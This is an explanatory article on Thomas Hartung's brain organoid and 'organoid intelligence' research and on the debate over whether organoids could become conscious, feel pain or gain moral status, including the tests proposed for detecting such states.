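# Thomas Hartung on whether brain organoids could become sentient or have moral status

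## Who is Thomas Hartung, and what is organoid intelligence?

Thomas Hartung is a pharmacologist and toxicologist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, where he directs the Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing. His laboratory grows brain organoids, small three-dimensional cultures of brain cells derived from stem cells, which reproduce some features of the developing brain. He also leads an effort to give these cultures input, output and training so that they learn or compute, which he and his colleagues call organoid intelligence, or OI. This work has led him to ask whether a piece of living human brain tissue could have experiences, and whether it would then have moral status, meaning that it would count morally for its own sake. Hartung holds that today's organoids are not conscious, and that researchers must watch for signs that this is changing.

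### From animal testing to brain tissue

Hartung disliked his early research with mice and rats. He told Mohesenin (2023), in *Exploring the newest alternative to animal testing*, that he would need "a very large glass of whisky" in the evening. During his doctorate he studied diseases in cell cultures, and the head of the animal facility pointed out that this was an alternative to animal testing. Colleagues warned him that working in this niche could end his career. By 2023 he held a chair in evidence-based toxicology and had more than 620 publications.

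Hartung began studying the brain because of autism. Animal tests for chemicals that might contribute to it cost 1.4 million dollars per substance and, in his view, detect nothing useful, so from 2005 his group looked for a replacement that used cells. Living human brain cells were hard to obtain until 2006, when researchers developed a way to turn body cells, such as skin cells, back into stem cells, which laboratories can then grow into neurons. Hartung says that in 2016 his group became the fourth to produce brain organoids and the first to mass-produce standardised ones. Standardisation matters most to a toxicologist because a test needs many near-identical samples.

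The Johns Hopkins organoids are less than half a millimetre in diameter and contain fewer than 100,000 cells, according to *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues, 2023), the paper that set out the new field. They are about one three-millionth the size of a human brain. Other groups had grown organoids 3 to 5 millimetres across. Most of the Johns Hopkins organoids fire spontaneously and react to electrical pulses. About 40 per cent of their axons, the fibres along which neurons send signals, have an insulating layer of myelin, compared with about half in a human brain.

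However, most organoids have no blood vessels, so nutrients seep in only about 0.3 millimetres and the cells further inside starve. A later review by Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence from ethical, legal, and social points of view* (2024), listed several limitations: immature cells, poorly organised cortical layers, large differences between organoids, and no whole-brain organisation or connectivity.

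Some of these gaps have since narrowed. In September 2026, The Transmitter's *Polarized cortical organoids mimic brain's regional layout* (2026) described organoids whose gene expression shifts from front to back as it does in the cortex of a second-trimester fetus, although this gradient is still far from a set of connected brain regions. *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on a team that kept organoids alive for five years. *From Principles to Practice* (Montojo, 2026) describes how another team transplanted human cortical organoids into mice, where the tissue grew extensively and connected with the animals' nervous systems. In October 2026, The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age* (2026) still listed dead cores among the limitations.

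### How a denial became a research programme

Once Hartung had organoids to show, people asked him whether they were thinking, or even conscious. He told Hollender (2023), in *My dream is for AI and brain organoids to explore each other's capabilities*, that he used to say no because they were "too tiny" and, more importantly, had no input or output, "so what would they be thinking about?" Later he began to wonder what would happen if they had both, and he dates the birth of OI to that thought. The version he gave Mohesenin starts with a talk in 2016 that shocked some of his listeners, and there he doesn't mention size and gives only the lack of input and output as his reason. In both versions, he went on to try to give organoids the input and output they lacked.

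Hartung defines OI as reproducing cognitive functions, such as learning and sensory processing, in a lab-grown model of the human brain. The plan published by Smirnova and colleagues first calls for larger organoids, of about 10 million cells; Hartung put the current figure at 50,000 neurons. Tissue that large would starve without perfusion, the pumping of nutrients and oxygen through it, so the plan includes networks of tiny channels to take the place of a blood supply.

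Standard electrode chips are flat and rigid, so they touch a spherical organoid at only a few points. The Johns Hopkins group therefore grows organoids inside soft shells that fold around them, with electrodes over the whole surface that both stimulate the tissue and record from it. The idea comes from EEG caps, which record brain activity from the scalp.

Training an organoid depends on joining those two functions in a loop. In an open-loop experiment, researchers send signals in and measure the response. In a closed loop, the cells' activity changes something in a real or simulated environment, and the next signals they receive reflect that change. Smirnova and colleagues count it as learning when an organoid gives a particular response to a particular pattern of stimulation more often, and retains that response. They later want to connect brain organoids to retinal organoids, which react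 to light, and eventually to other brain organoids.

Hartung sees uses for organoid intelligence (OI) in basic neuroscience, drug and toxicity testing, and computing. The case for testing is the most concrete. Lena Smirnova, first author of the OI paper, told Fierce Biotech (*Neuron, meet silicon*) that a model brain should process information, just as a model lung should breathe and a model liver should metabolise. A model brain that cannot learn cannot show that a pesticide impairs learning or that a drug restores it. Hartung's laboratory already has organoids from the cells of Alzheimer's patients, and he wants to find out whether their memory function differs from that of healthy organoids and whether a substance can repair it.

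Organoid computing attracts the headlines, but Hartung told Fierce Biotech that running a laptop on brain cells is "not going to happen." Smirnova and colleagues estimated that a human brain matches the speed of Frontier, the leading supercomputer of 2022, while using about 20 watts instead of 21 megawatts. They meant only to illustrate how efficient brains are, and the comparison is a poor guide to the efficiency of an organoid, which needs an incubator and a rack of electronics. Talavera and Ulmann (2025), in *Brain Organoid Computing*, list lifespan, reproducibility, processing power and interfacing among the unsolved problems.

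### Who wrote the main texts

Hartung's name is on all the founding documents of OI, but he contributed more to some than to others. The first, *The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence* (2023), grew out of an online workshop in February 2022. Hartung, Smirnova and their colleague Itzy Morales Pantoja drafted it, and 43 people signed it, including the three drafters. It is a short call to develop the field and includes a commitment to be alert to any emerging consciousness.

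The OI paper, with Hartung as senior author, appeared on 28 February 2023, the same day as the Declaration. Its many authors all stated that they had contributed substantially, so its claims are joint positions, and individual sentences can't safely be attributed to Hartung alone. Several authors also had a financial stake in the technology. Hartung receives a share of the royalties from a Johns Hopkins patent on producing brain organoids and consults for AxoSim, which licenses the patent.

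Hartung had a larger role in the 2024 review, which he drafted and for which he is first and corresponding author. It appeared in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, where he was field chief editor in 2023. But long stretches of the review report other scholars' arguments, so the interviews are better evidence of what Hartung himself thinks.

### DishBrain

To show that OI is possible, Hartung cites an experiment from Melbourne that used flat layers of neurons rather than organoids. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team grew the neurons on electrode chips and connected them to a version of the video game Pong, a system they named DishBrain. Some of the cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Popular Science's *What Pong-playing brain cells can teach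 us about better medicine and AI* reported that the system used 800,000 cells. Brett Kagan, who works at the company Cortical Labs, later became a co-author of the OI paper.

The game had a single paddle, and the ball bounced off the other three walls. Eight electrodes stimulated one part of the culture, with the location of the pulses representing the ball's height and their rate representing its distance. The computer moved the paddle up in response to more firing in one of the culture's other regions, and down in response to more firing in another.

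The team couldn't offer the culture food or pleasure as a reward, so they used predictability. After a hit, every electrode delivered the same brief, regular burst. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The idea comes from the free energy principle, a theory that any self-organising system tends to reduce the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses. If the theory holds for neurons in a dish, their activity should shift towards patterns that prevent the unpredictable stimulation, which here means hitting the ball.

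The cultures improved. Over 399 sessions, the researchers compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen, and the average rally grew longer only when living neurons received the game's signals. It did not grow when the chip held no cells, when neurons moved the paddle without any information about the ball, or when random noise drove a simulated paddle. The human cultures began below most of the controls and finished slightly ahead of the mouse cultures. In a second experiment of 486 sessions, the team varied the feedback. Cultures did not improve if they received the ball's position but missing had no consequence, or if a miss only paused the signals.

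The controls are good evidence that feedback changed how the neurons behaved, but weaker evidence of anything like memory. Performance improved within sessions but did not rise significantly from day to day over the three days of the second experiment. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist commenting for the Science Media Centre, considered the work important but described what the cells did as "simple" circuit responses. Hartung told Hollender that repeating the result with organoids would already count as OI, which implies that OI in his sense did not yet exist in early 2023. Smirnova and colleagues also knew of no relevant earlier work that had used brain organoids as learning systems.

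### The quarrel over "sentience"

The title of the DishBrain paper drew criticism. In March 2023 thirty researchers published an objection in *Neuron*, the journal that had carried the paper. Two of them, Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk, wrote the letter, and the others commented and signed. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), the group disputed the central claim that a single layer of neurons could show intelligent and sentient behaviour. They argued that no consensus on the meaning of either word supported using it this way, and that the results were too weak for the conclusions. They also warned that the wording could set off ethical debates "fueled by misunderstanding".

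The DishBrain team replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They denied overselling and said they had meant the word to be "deflationary". They explained that the literature on the free energy principle gives everyday words technical meanings. For example, "surprise" is a quantity from information theory and a "belief" is a probability distribution. The original paper had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The team agreed that misunderstanding should not drive ethical debate and proposed that future papers include glossaries, citing the forthcoming OI paper as an example.

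The reply makes clear that the team was using "sentience" in a narrow sense. Under this definition, the title means only that neurons adapted their activity to incoming signals, which the data support. It leaves open whether the neurons felt anything. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, a member of the team, had already said in Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong* that the cultures "have no sense of reward and punishment". But the objectors were right that few readers who see "sentience" in a headline will take it to mean adaptation to a signal. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a follow-up study from 2025, describes DishBrain as displaying "simple biological intelligence", which is a milder phrase, although the word "intelligence" is also disputed.

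Consciousness is having any subjective experience. Sentience, as ethicists usually understand it, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as comfort or pain. Responsiveness is reacting to sensory input, with or without experience. A lamp that switches on when someone walks past is responsive. The neuroscientist Anil Seth draws the same distinction in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He cites the DishBrain papers as examples of "sentience" used to mean mere responsiveness, and avoids the word because it confuses people.

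The glossary in Smirnova and colleagues' OI paper clears up only part of the confusion. They defined sentience in organoids as basic responsiveness to sensory input such as light or heat. They defined consciousness in a hypothetical organoid as being responsive to and "aware of" the environment. The second definition essentially adds only "aware of," which they put in quotation marks and did not explain.

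Hartung's collaborators also don't all mean the same thing by "sentience". Alysson Muotri, a co-author of the OI paper, and two colleagues proposed a stronger meaning in *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns* (2023). It defines sentience as the capacity to perceive stimuli and form a feeling that guides the response. They treat this as a potential for consciousness, short of conscious experience, and think it will probably emerge in organoids that receive the right kind of continued stimulation. Kagan and colleagues cited the paper as having found their own definition useful.

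Distinguishing sentience as felt experience from sentience as responsiveness mostly resolves an apparent contradiction in the 2024 review. Hartung and colleagues repeated the claim that the DishBrain neurons "exhibit sentience", but later wrote that organoids "clearly lack capacities for consciousness or cognition currently". If sentience means felt experience, these statements conflict, because felt experience is conscious, and it would be odd for a flat layer of neurons to have it when the more complex organoid does not. If sentience means responsiveness, both statements can be true. But Hartung and colleagues did not define the term when they repeated the claim, and in discussing moral status they named sentience as one of the attributes that can confer it. They cannot have meant responsiveness there, because then even a responsive lamp could have moral status.

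When speaking for himself, Hartung has used "sentient" in the stronger sense. In July 2023, nine months after the DishBrain paper reported sentience in a dish, he told Mohesenin that "at some point, we might produce something which is sentient or conscious".

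## Why does Hartung expect no consciousness, and would scaling up change that?

Hartung gave his firmest reassurance in an interview with Rao for the online magazine Inverse, *Future Computers Could Run on Lab-grown "Brains"*. When Rao asked what would happen if organoids became self-aware, Hartung said nobody should expect suffering, self-awareness or consciousness from them "for the foreseeable future". He said researchers still have to discuss the possibility because people feel uneasy about it.

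Elsewhere he has been more guarded. In spring 2023 he told Verny, in *Prof. Thomas Hartung, MD, PhD, Organoids, Intelligence in a Dish*, that he saw no risk of consciousness in the foreseeable future, but that OI might in principle make organoids aware of their environment. In 2024, on WORC.Community's *Organoids and a large portion of Chips!*, he called consciousness in present organoids "not very likely". He added that his team was already building organoids 5 millimetres to 1 centimetre across, and that once those had access to more complex information, "we don't know what is happening here".

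The 2024 answer is more defensible. Over the years, Hartung has given three reasons for expecting no consciousness in the foreseeable future: organoids are too small, they have no input or output, and they have no pain receptors. But that forecast has to cover the organoids he plans to build as well as those he has, and he plans to change most of these features.

### Size

Hartung often compares his standard organoids to a fly, which has about as many neurons. He told Rao that this makes them "not really worth training". The small size that is supposed to reassure people is therefore also a defect he wants to fix, by growing an organoid about 1 centimetre across and keeping it alive with perfusion. He doesn't expect this to be especially hard ("not rocket science"), since other laboratories have done it for other organs.

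Cell numbers rise steeply with size because volume grows with the cube of the diameter. Going from 0.5 to 10 millimetres multiplies the diameter by 20 and the volume by 8,000. Present organoids have up to 100,000 cells, so a centimetre-wide one would have up to 800 million at the same density. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* gives a goal of 10 million cells, which at that density would fit into a ball about 2.3 millimetres wide. What Hartung described to Rao therefore goes well beyond the published target.

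He also said that such an organoid would be twice the size of a mouse brain, but it would be only about a third heavier. A sphere 1 centimetre across has a volume of 0.52 cubic centimetres and would weigh just over half a gram, while a mouse brain weighs about 0.4 grams. The cell count is less certain. A mouse brain has roughly 100 million cells, about 70 million of them neurons, and the figure of 800 million assumes that the organoid's cells stay packed about six times as densely as a mouse's. At mouse density it would have nearer 130 million. Both numbers are well below the roughly 3 billion cells in the neocortex of a human fetus at 12 weeks and the 86 billion neurons in an adult brain.

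Scaling up would thus take Hartung's organoids from the range of insects to that of small mammals. This weakens his argument from size, but it doesn't show that the larger organoid would be conscious, because cell counts alone are weak evidence of consciousness. The New York Times (2025) reported that organoids in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard contain as many as two million cells, and that a single one can have more neurons than a honeybee's brain. In 2024, hundreds of scientists signed a declaration that there is a "realistic possibility of conscious experience" in many animals, including honeybees, though other researchers called it premature. If only the number of neurons mattered, Arlotta's organoids would already have as good a claim to consciousness as honeybees. But a bee's neurons also form specialised regions that process sights and smells and control its body.

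The variety of cell types matters too. Sergiu Pașca, a Stanford neuroscientist who builds organoids, told Carroll (2026), in *Sergiu Pasca on What We Can Learn from Artificial Brain Organoids*, that the human brain has close to 2,000 cell types, compared with perhaps 50 to 100 in the liver. A larger organoid made of the same few types would still lack most of that variety.

Besides perfusion, researchers can grow larger organoids by transplanting them into mice. *Mäuse mit Großhirn aus menschlichen Stammzellen* (Knoblich, Helmstaedter and Schäfer, 2026) describes work at Stanford with mice bred without part of the cortex and the hippocampus. In these mice, a transplanted organoid filled most of the gap and developed structures resembling neocortex. This tissue is inside a living animal, so the comparison with an isolated ball of cells no longer holds.

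### Input and output

Hartung conceded to Verny that organoid intelligence (OI) undercuts his argument that organoids won't be conscious because they lack input and output. The argument may still reassure people who worry about an ordinary organoid in an incubator, but it doesn't apply to the ones he trains.

In 2024 Hartung fell back on the argument that his organoids receive very little input. He told WORC.Community that the only thing they had to think about was the very abstract signals of a video game. That is a fair description of a few electrical pulses, but input can be more or less limited, and he intends to enrich it.

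Researchers also dispute how much the lack of input proves. In *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that sceptics treat it as a "fatal flaw" in any case for conscious organoids. The paper counters with dreams and phantom limb pain, which people experience without a matching outside stimulus. But everyone who dreams or feels a phantom limb has a brain that developed inside a body, so these examples don't show that a brain could have experiences if it had never had any input.

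### What organoids have done so far

Hartung told Rao that he wanted to go beyond DishBrain's short-term learning and show long-term learning in an organoid, ideally of a sequence of tasks. He expected to control robots with organoids within about a year. By 2024 his group was using organoids to play a simple video game and, over Bluetooth, to steer a small robot around obstacles. He said these experiments had only started.

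In October 2026 ntv's *Drei gezüchtete Mini-Gehirne können Blindenschrift lesen* (2026) reported that three lab-grown "mini-brains" could read Braille. The story fits a University of Bristol experiment that Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) had described the year before in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, though the experiment was much more modest than the headline. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across each of the 26 Braille letters, ten times at each of five depths, producing 1,300 recordings. The team converted each recording into electrical pulses and delivered them through eight electrodes to an organoid about half a millimetre wide. They then counted the organoid's electrical spikes over the next half second, and a conventional machine-learning program guessed the letter from the counts.

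The program identified the letter correctly 61 per cent of the time with one organoid and 83 per cent with three combined, compared with about 4 per cent for random guessing. The responses of the three organoids also held up better against artificial noise than the original stimulation pattern did, so the tissue contributed something useful. But the experiment was open-loop, so the organoids got no feedback on the guesses. The program learned which spikes went with which letter, while the organoids only had to respond differently to different pulses. This shows that the organoids were responsive, but it is little evidence that the tissue learned and no evidence that it experienced anything.

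Brainoware, a system built by Feng Guo's group at Indiana University, similarly divides the work between an organoid and a computer. The group turned recordings of eight people saying two vowels into electrical signals and sent the signals to an organoid. Over two days, a computer learned to use the organoid's response to tell the vowels apart.

The longest-lived organoids come from Arlotta's team, which, Tangermann reported, grew 34 of them and sequenced their RNA every six months for five years. The previous record was 694 days. The organoids' biological age, judged by genetic markers, kept pace with their time in the dish. According to The New York Times, the neurons of a five-year-old organoid resemble those of a child in kindergarten. They matured this far without external stimulation, and Arlotta is now adding light-sensitive cells, which she suspects will make the organoids more complex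 and longer-lived. "Immature" is therefore becoming a poor general description of organoid cells, although having mature cells does not make an organoid a mature brain.

### Pain receptors

Hartung told Rao that many people are concerned that organoids could suffer, and added, "If I don't give them pain receptors, there cannot be pain reception." This is literally true, but it doesn't answer the concern. Pain reception, or nociception, is the detection of damage by specialised nerve endings. Feeling pain is an experience that usually follows detection but can occur without it. Suffering is broader still and includes fear and distress, which don't require injury.

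Detection and feeling can each occur without the other. People who have lost a leg may feel pain in the missing foot, where no receptors remain, and a stroke can cause lasting pain, known as central pain, by damaging pathways inside the brain. Pașca's laboratory has produced detection without, as far as anyone can tell, any feeling. His team made organoids for the four regions of the nervous system that carry pain signals from skin to brain and joined them into an assembloid. When they exposed the sensory neurons to the molecule that makes chillies hot, signals travelled along the chain and neurons in all four regions fired in synchrony. The synchrony was stronger in assembloids with a mutation that makes people highly sensitive to pain.

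Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told The New York Times that today's assembloids are too simple to suffer. He worries more about memory and continuity of experience, because a larger assembloid might conceivably remember pain signals and dread their return. Hartung hopes to establish long-term memory in his organoids.

Leaving out pain receptors is still a sensible precaution because it removes the most common cause of pain. But it prevents suffering only if the organoid can't have bad experiences in some other way. Today's organoids probably can't, because they are too simple.

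### The Greely dilemma

Hartung took up organoids partly to spare animals. An organoid can replace an animal brain only to the extent that it works like one, but the more it does, the more reason there is to ask whether it can suffer like the animal. This is called the Greely dilemma, after Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who wrote in 2021 of an "onrushing ethical dilemma" in research on substitutes for the human brain.

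Wood and colleagues use the same idea to challenge neuroscientists who dismiss organoid consciousness. These neuroscientists justify their work by saying that organoids faithfully reproduce human brain development, but that development also produces consciousness. They can't easily deny the likeness in response to ethical concerns after relying on it to apply for funding.

Greely's example is close to Hartung's plan. In Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), Greely said he wasn't worried yet, but that 20 carefully chosen organoids joined into an assembloid could be about the size of a mouse brain. Scientists are fairly sure that mice feel pain, and the law regulates experiments that hurt them. For organoids, Greely said, "there's nobody to regulate them". On his account, replacing a mouse with such an assembloid could leave an experiment unregulated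 without anyone knowing whether the replacement had reduced suffering.

The dilemma is less strict than it appears, though, because a model can be good in one respect and poor in others. Arlotta calls organoids "reductionist replicas" that share some features with a brain and lack many more. A test for whether a pesticide harms learning needs connections between neurons that change with use, but it may not need the brain-wide organisation that experience might depend on. It is an open question whether researchers can have the useful features without the worrying ones, and Hartung can leave out less than most. Researchers who use organoids to study how cells migrate in the fetus don't need senses or memory, whereas he wants to combine both in a larger piece of tissue.

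### Is it too early to rule consciousness out?

Most specialists share Hartung's view of present organoids. Wood and colleagues, who think many specialists state this view too confidently, cite a 2023 survey which concluded that the scientific community did not yet regard organoid consciousness as a pertinent issue. They also cite the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which found "no biological evidence" of consciousness or pain perception that would call for stricter review.

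They give three reasons to doubt this confidence. First, nobody knows what produces consciousness, so nobody can be certain which missing feature rules it out. Second, organoids already show some of the networks and rhythms that researchers associate with consciousness, including electrical patterns like those of preterm infants. Third, researchers are overcoming the technical limits on organoids' size and complexity. Wood and colleagues add that although scientists supply scaffolds and nutrients, the cells organise themselves by following the same genetic programme that leads to consciousness in a fetus. They conclude that sceptics should have to explain why consciousness would be the one function that fails to appear.

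They limit the claim to organoids that contain several brain regions, or assembloids of different regions, so it doesn't cover the more common organoids that model a single region. They leave open what the consciousness would be like and whether it would matter morally. They also grant that even a mature network might be an "empty house" with no experience in it.

The argument works well against anyone who says that organoid consciousness is impossible or biologically unfounded, but it does much less to show that it's likely. A fetal cortex develops along with the rest of the brain and a body, and nobody knows how far its programme would run without them. Some researchers think that connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, make conscious pain possible. Wood and colleagues wrote that organoids had reached the gene activity of a fetal brain at up to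 24 weeks, just short of the period when these connections form. The cells in Arlotta's organoids have since gone far past that age, but an organoid of cortex alone can't form the connections at any age because it has no thalamus.

Greely gives essentially this reply. He told Undark that organoids aren't big enough to be brains but, more importantly, "they don't have the right architecture". Undark compares an organoid to a broom closet or a stairwell, which nobody would mistake for a skyscraper. Not all of Hartung's co-authors on the OI paper agree with him. One of them, Alysson Muotri, is among the few who think organoids may already be conscious in "their own way", though not as humans are.

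Guo's group has built phone-sized devices that each hold half a dozen organoids wired together, and hopes to scale up to hundreds of clusters. Hyun, who works with Guo on the ethics, thinks such an array might spontaneously gain some features of a human brain, and that it is the organoid system most likely to support consciousness, if any can. Pașca is dismissive of companies that promise computers of this kind. "Attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous," he told The New York Times. He wants oversight to be based on what organoids are, not on what people hope or fear they might be.

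Pașca objects to current hype and Hyun worries about the future, so both can be right. Both signed the same call for worldwide oversight in November 2025. Greely's point about architecture suggests that trouble is more likely to come from added structure than from added cells. Wiring together a hundred copies of the same organoid adds cells but little structure, while joining different regions in the order a brain connects them, as Pașca did with the pain pathway, adds structure even with few cells. Hartung's plan to connect brain organoids to retinal organoids and then to one another is a step toward more structure. As Hyun points out, there is no agreement on what to look for or how to tell when an organoid has crossed the threshold.

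## When would an organoid have moral status, and how would anyone tell?

In the 2024 review, Hartung and colleagues accept that crossing a threshold could change what people owe to an organoid. They hold that moral status depends on functional capacities, and their main example is sentience. In their view, human neurons don't confer moral status by themselves, however many there are.

Ordinary medical practice fits this view. A surgeon who treats epilepsy by removing a piece of cortex takes out far more human neurons than any current organoid contains, and nobody thinks the surgeon has wronged the removed piece.

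Hartung and colleagues add that current organoids "likely lack moral status akin to human persons", though this could change as the tissue becomes more complex. This is weak reassurance, because a mouse also lacks the moral status of a person and it is still wrong to torture one. The more pressing question is whether the organoids Hartung wants to build could come to matter as much as a mouse.

### Deliberate creation and benefit to patients

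In their review, Hartung and colleagues also treat an organoid's origin as relevant to its moral standing, because scientists engineer organoids for human purposes, whereas embryos develop naturally. But breeders produce laboratory mice for human purposes too, and those mice feel pain like any others. Some parents have conceived a child partly so that it could donate cells to a sick sibling, and that child has the same moral status as any other child. If anything, deliberate creation adds to the maker's responsibility, because whoever designs an organoid has some control over what it will be able to feel.

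The comparison with embryos suggests a better argument. An embryo in a womb may become a person and an organoid can't, so anyone who values embryos for that potential has a reason to treat organoids differently. But that reason depends on what the organoid could become, not on what its maker intended, and it doesn't show that an already sentient organoid lacks moral status.

Hartung and colleagues also argue that duties to patients may justify deliberately creating organoids with limited capabilities. This is plausible, but an organoid could have moral status even if creating it is justified. People who accept experiments on mice to develop new medicines can still think the mice matter, and so want researchers to use fewer of them and hurt them less. The review calls its rationale "utilitarian", and a utilitarian would have to weigh any suffering by the organoids against the benefits to patients.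 Since Hartung's laboratory mass-produces organoids, even slight suffering in each could add up.

### Other grounds for moral status

The review summarises a rival account by Lomax Boyd, a Johns Hopkins bioethicist who signed the Baltimore Declaration, and N. Lipshitz. They base moral status on four features. Roughly, an entity has an evaluative stance if things can be good or bad from its point of view, self-directedness if it has some concern with itself, agency if it acts on its aims, and other-directedness if it relates to others. On this account, consciousness matters morally if it makes these capacities possible.

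The DishBrain cultures had something faintly like agency, because their firing moved a paddle and changed in response to feedback. But if Friston is right that they had no sense of reward or punishment, then nothing was good or bad for them, so they had no evaluative stance.

If an entity needs all four features, newborn babies may not qualify. The philosopher J. J. Koplin similarly objected that the assumptions behind the stem cell society's permissive guidelines on human-animal chimeras could also be used to dismiss moral objections to infanticide. If an evaluative stance is enough, the account comes close to Hartung and colleagues' view that sentience is what counts.

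Many neuroscientists think that consciousness comes in degrees. Kreitmair, in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, argues that this doesn't mean a more conscious organoid has a higher moral status and deserves more protection. One reason this might be right is that a patient drifting in and out of awareness after a head injury doesn't count for less than an alert visitor. A dim awareness filled with pain would also call for more urgent help than a rich and contented one, so the amount of consciousness doesn't settle how well a life is going. Even a perfect measure of consciousness would therefore leave out much of what an ethics committee needs to know.

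### What Hartung and his co-authors propose

*The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence* commits its signatories to watch for any form of consciousness in organoids and to "mitigate and safeguard against this". This most naturally means that they want to prevent consciousness. That is reasonable, since an organoid that never feels anything needs no protection from suffering.

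It is hard to reconcile with another idea in the 2024 review. Hartung and colleagues suggest that researchers could learn what gives rise to consciousness by varying organoids' complexity, sensory input and integration of information. But someone would have to produce a conscious organoid to identify which factors are sufficient.

The main safeguard in the OI paper is embedded ethics, which places ethicists inside the research team to identify and analyse problems as they arise. Smirnova and colleagues also wanted to involve the public. Researchers would describe a specific application, ethicists would analyse it, and members of the public with different moral views would evaluate it. The results would then go back to the researchers.

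According to the 2024 review, surveys find general support for organoid research that aims to reduce suffering from disease, along with worries about consciousness, chimeras and commercialisation. But most people know little about organoids, and hype easily sways their opinions. Surveys can help to decide which uses are acceptable, but they can't show whether an organoid feels anything, so keeping the promise to stay alert depends on having a test that can.

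### Measuring the response to a pulse

The best-developed candidate comes from hospitals, where doctors need to know whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. It is called the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, and it works as follows:

1. A magnetic coil held against the scalp sends a brief pulse into the cortex.
2. EEG electrodes record the brain's response over roughly the next third of a second.
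3. Software works out which parts of the cortex responded at each moment and records the result as a grid of ones and zeros.
4. An algorithm compresses the grid, much as a computer zips a file. The harder the grid is to compress, the higher the index.

In dreamless sleep, the pulse tends to cause either a local response or a uniform wave that spreads widely, and both compress well. In a waking brain, regions affect one another but respond differently, so the resulting pattern compresses poorly. PCI is therefore based on the assumption that a conscious brain is both connected and varied.

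Researchers calibrated the index on 150 people. A cut-off of 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1, separated conscious from unconscious states without error. The researchers identified conscious states from people's reports of their experiences, given either at the time or after waking. Boly (2026), in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, describes the index as moving toward clinical use.

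In 2018 the philosopher Andrea Lavazza and the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini, who helped develop PCI, proposed assessing organoids in a similar way. Equipment is not a major obstacle, because an electrical pulse can replace the magnetic one, and the electrode shells at Johns Hopkins could deliver it and record the response.

The score is hard to interpret because the cut-off comes from whole human brains and the result depends on what the electrodes record and at what scale. Setting a new cut-off would require some organoids already known to be conscious and others known not to be, but no organoid can report an experience. Neuroscientists have computed a version of the index for slices of animal cortex. It is useful for describing how the network behaves, but few people would take a high score as proof that a slice was conscious. Hartung and colleagues acknowledge the general problem,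 writing that such measures need "comparative validation" before anyone applies them to organoids.

A rising score would still be a good reason to pause and look more closely, because it would mean that the organoid's responses were becoming more like those of a waking brain as it grew. A low score would reassure only those who think an organoid's consciousness would have to resemble a human's. No score can show whether an experience is pleasant or painful.

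### Tests built on theories

Another approach is to check whether an organoid meets the conditions set out in a theory of consciousness. The review mentions two of the best-known theories, which could lead to opposite conclusions about the same tissue.

Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, written Φ. Roughly, Φ measures how much the system as a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. Calculating it requires finding the way of dividing the system that makes the least difference. Counting only divisions into two parts, a system of *n* elements has 2^(*n*−1) − 1 of them. For 300 neurons that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a small organoid has far more cells than that, so researchers would have to use a rough substitute for Φ. The theory also allows very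 simple systems to be conscious, so someone who accepts it might find a trace of consciousness in tissue that nobody else worries about.

Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely enough for all the brain's specialised systems, such as those for vision, memory and planning, to use. Researchers look for "ignition", a sudden and sustained burst of activity across distant regions after a stimulus. An organoid that models a single region has no such set of systems, so on this theory it should not be conscious. But cultured neurons often fire together in sudden bursts, which an experimenter looking only for an abrupt, widespread response could mistake for ignition.

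The theories aren't settled even for adults who can describe what they see. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance for a joint experiment with 256 participants, published in 2025. Some predictions of each theory failed.

The evidence behind such theories also has a problem. In a typical masking experiment, a picture appears very briefly, followed by a pattern that can stop people from noticing it. Researchers then compare brain activity when people do and don't see the picture. Neuroscience News reported on an argument that masking and similar methods also disrupt the brain's ability to process information. The difference in activity may then reflect processing that happens without any experience. If so, finding the same activity in an organoid would show only that it processes signals, which nobody disputes.

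Croxford and Bayne note that knowing whether organoids are conscious would provide useful evidence for theories of consciousness. They are right, but using organoids this way is circular, because researchers need a good theory to tell whether an organoid is conscious.

### Behaviour without a body

Boyd and Lipshitz prefer to borrow from research on animals, which can't report their experiences either. They argue that anatomy isn't enough, and that nobody should attribute moral status to organoids without behavioural studies. A typical experiment tests whether an animal trades one thing off against another. For example, hermit crabs that receive small electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a shell they like than one they don't. This is hard to explain as a simple reflex, because the crab seems to weigh the shock against the shell.

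An ordinary organoid can't behave at all. Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* pointed out that it would fail the clinical test for consciousness because it can't blink or recoil from something painful. But a fully paralysed person may fail the test too, so failing it is weak evidence that an organoid isn't conscious.

OI partly solves this by connecting tissue to a game or a robot. Researchers could then offer an organoid a choice, such as between a predictable signal with a penalty and an unpredictable one without it. But software determines which spikes count as moving left or right, so some of the apparent behaviour comes from the software. A culture may also learn to avoid a stimulus because its connections change, without disliking anything. A flexible trade-off in a new situation would be better evidence than simple avoidance, though in an organoid it would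 still be far from proof.

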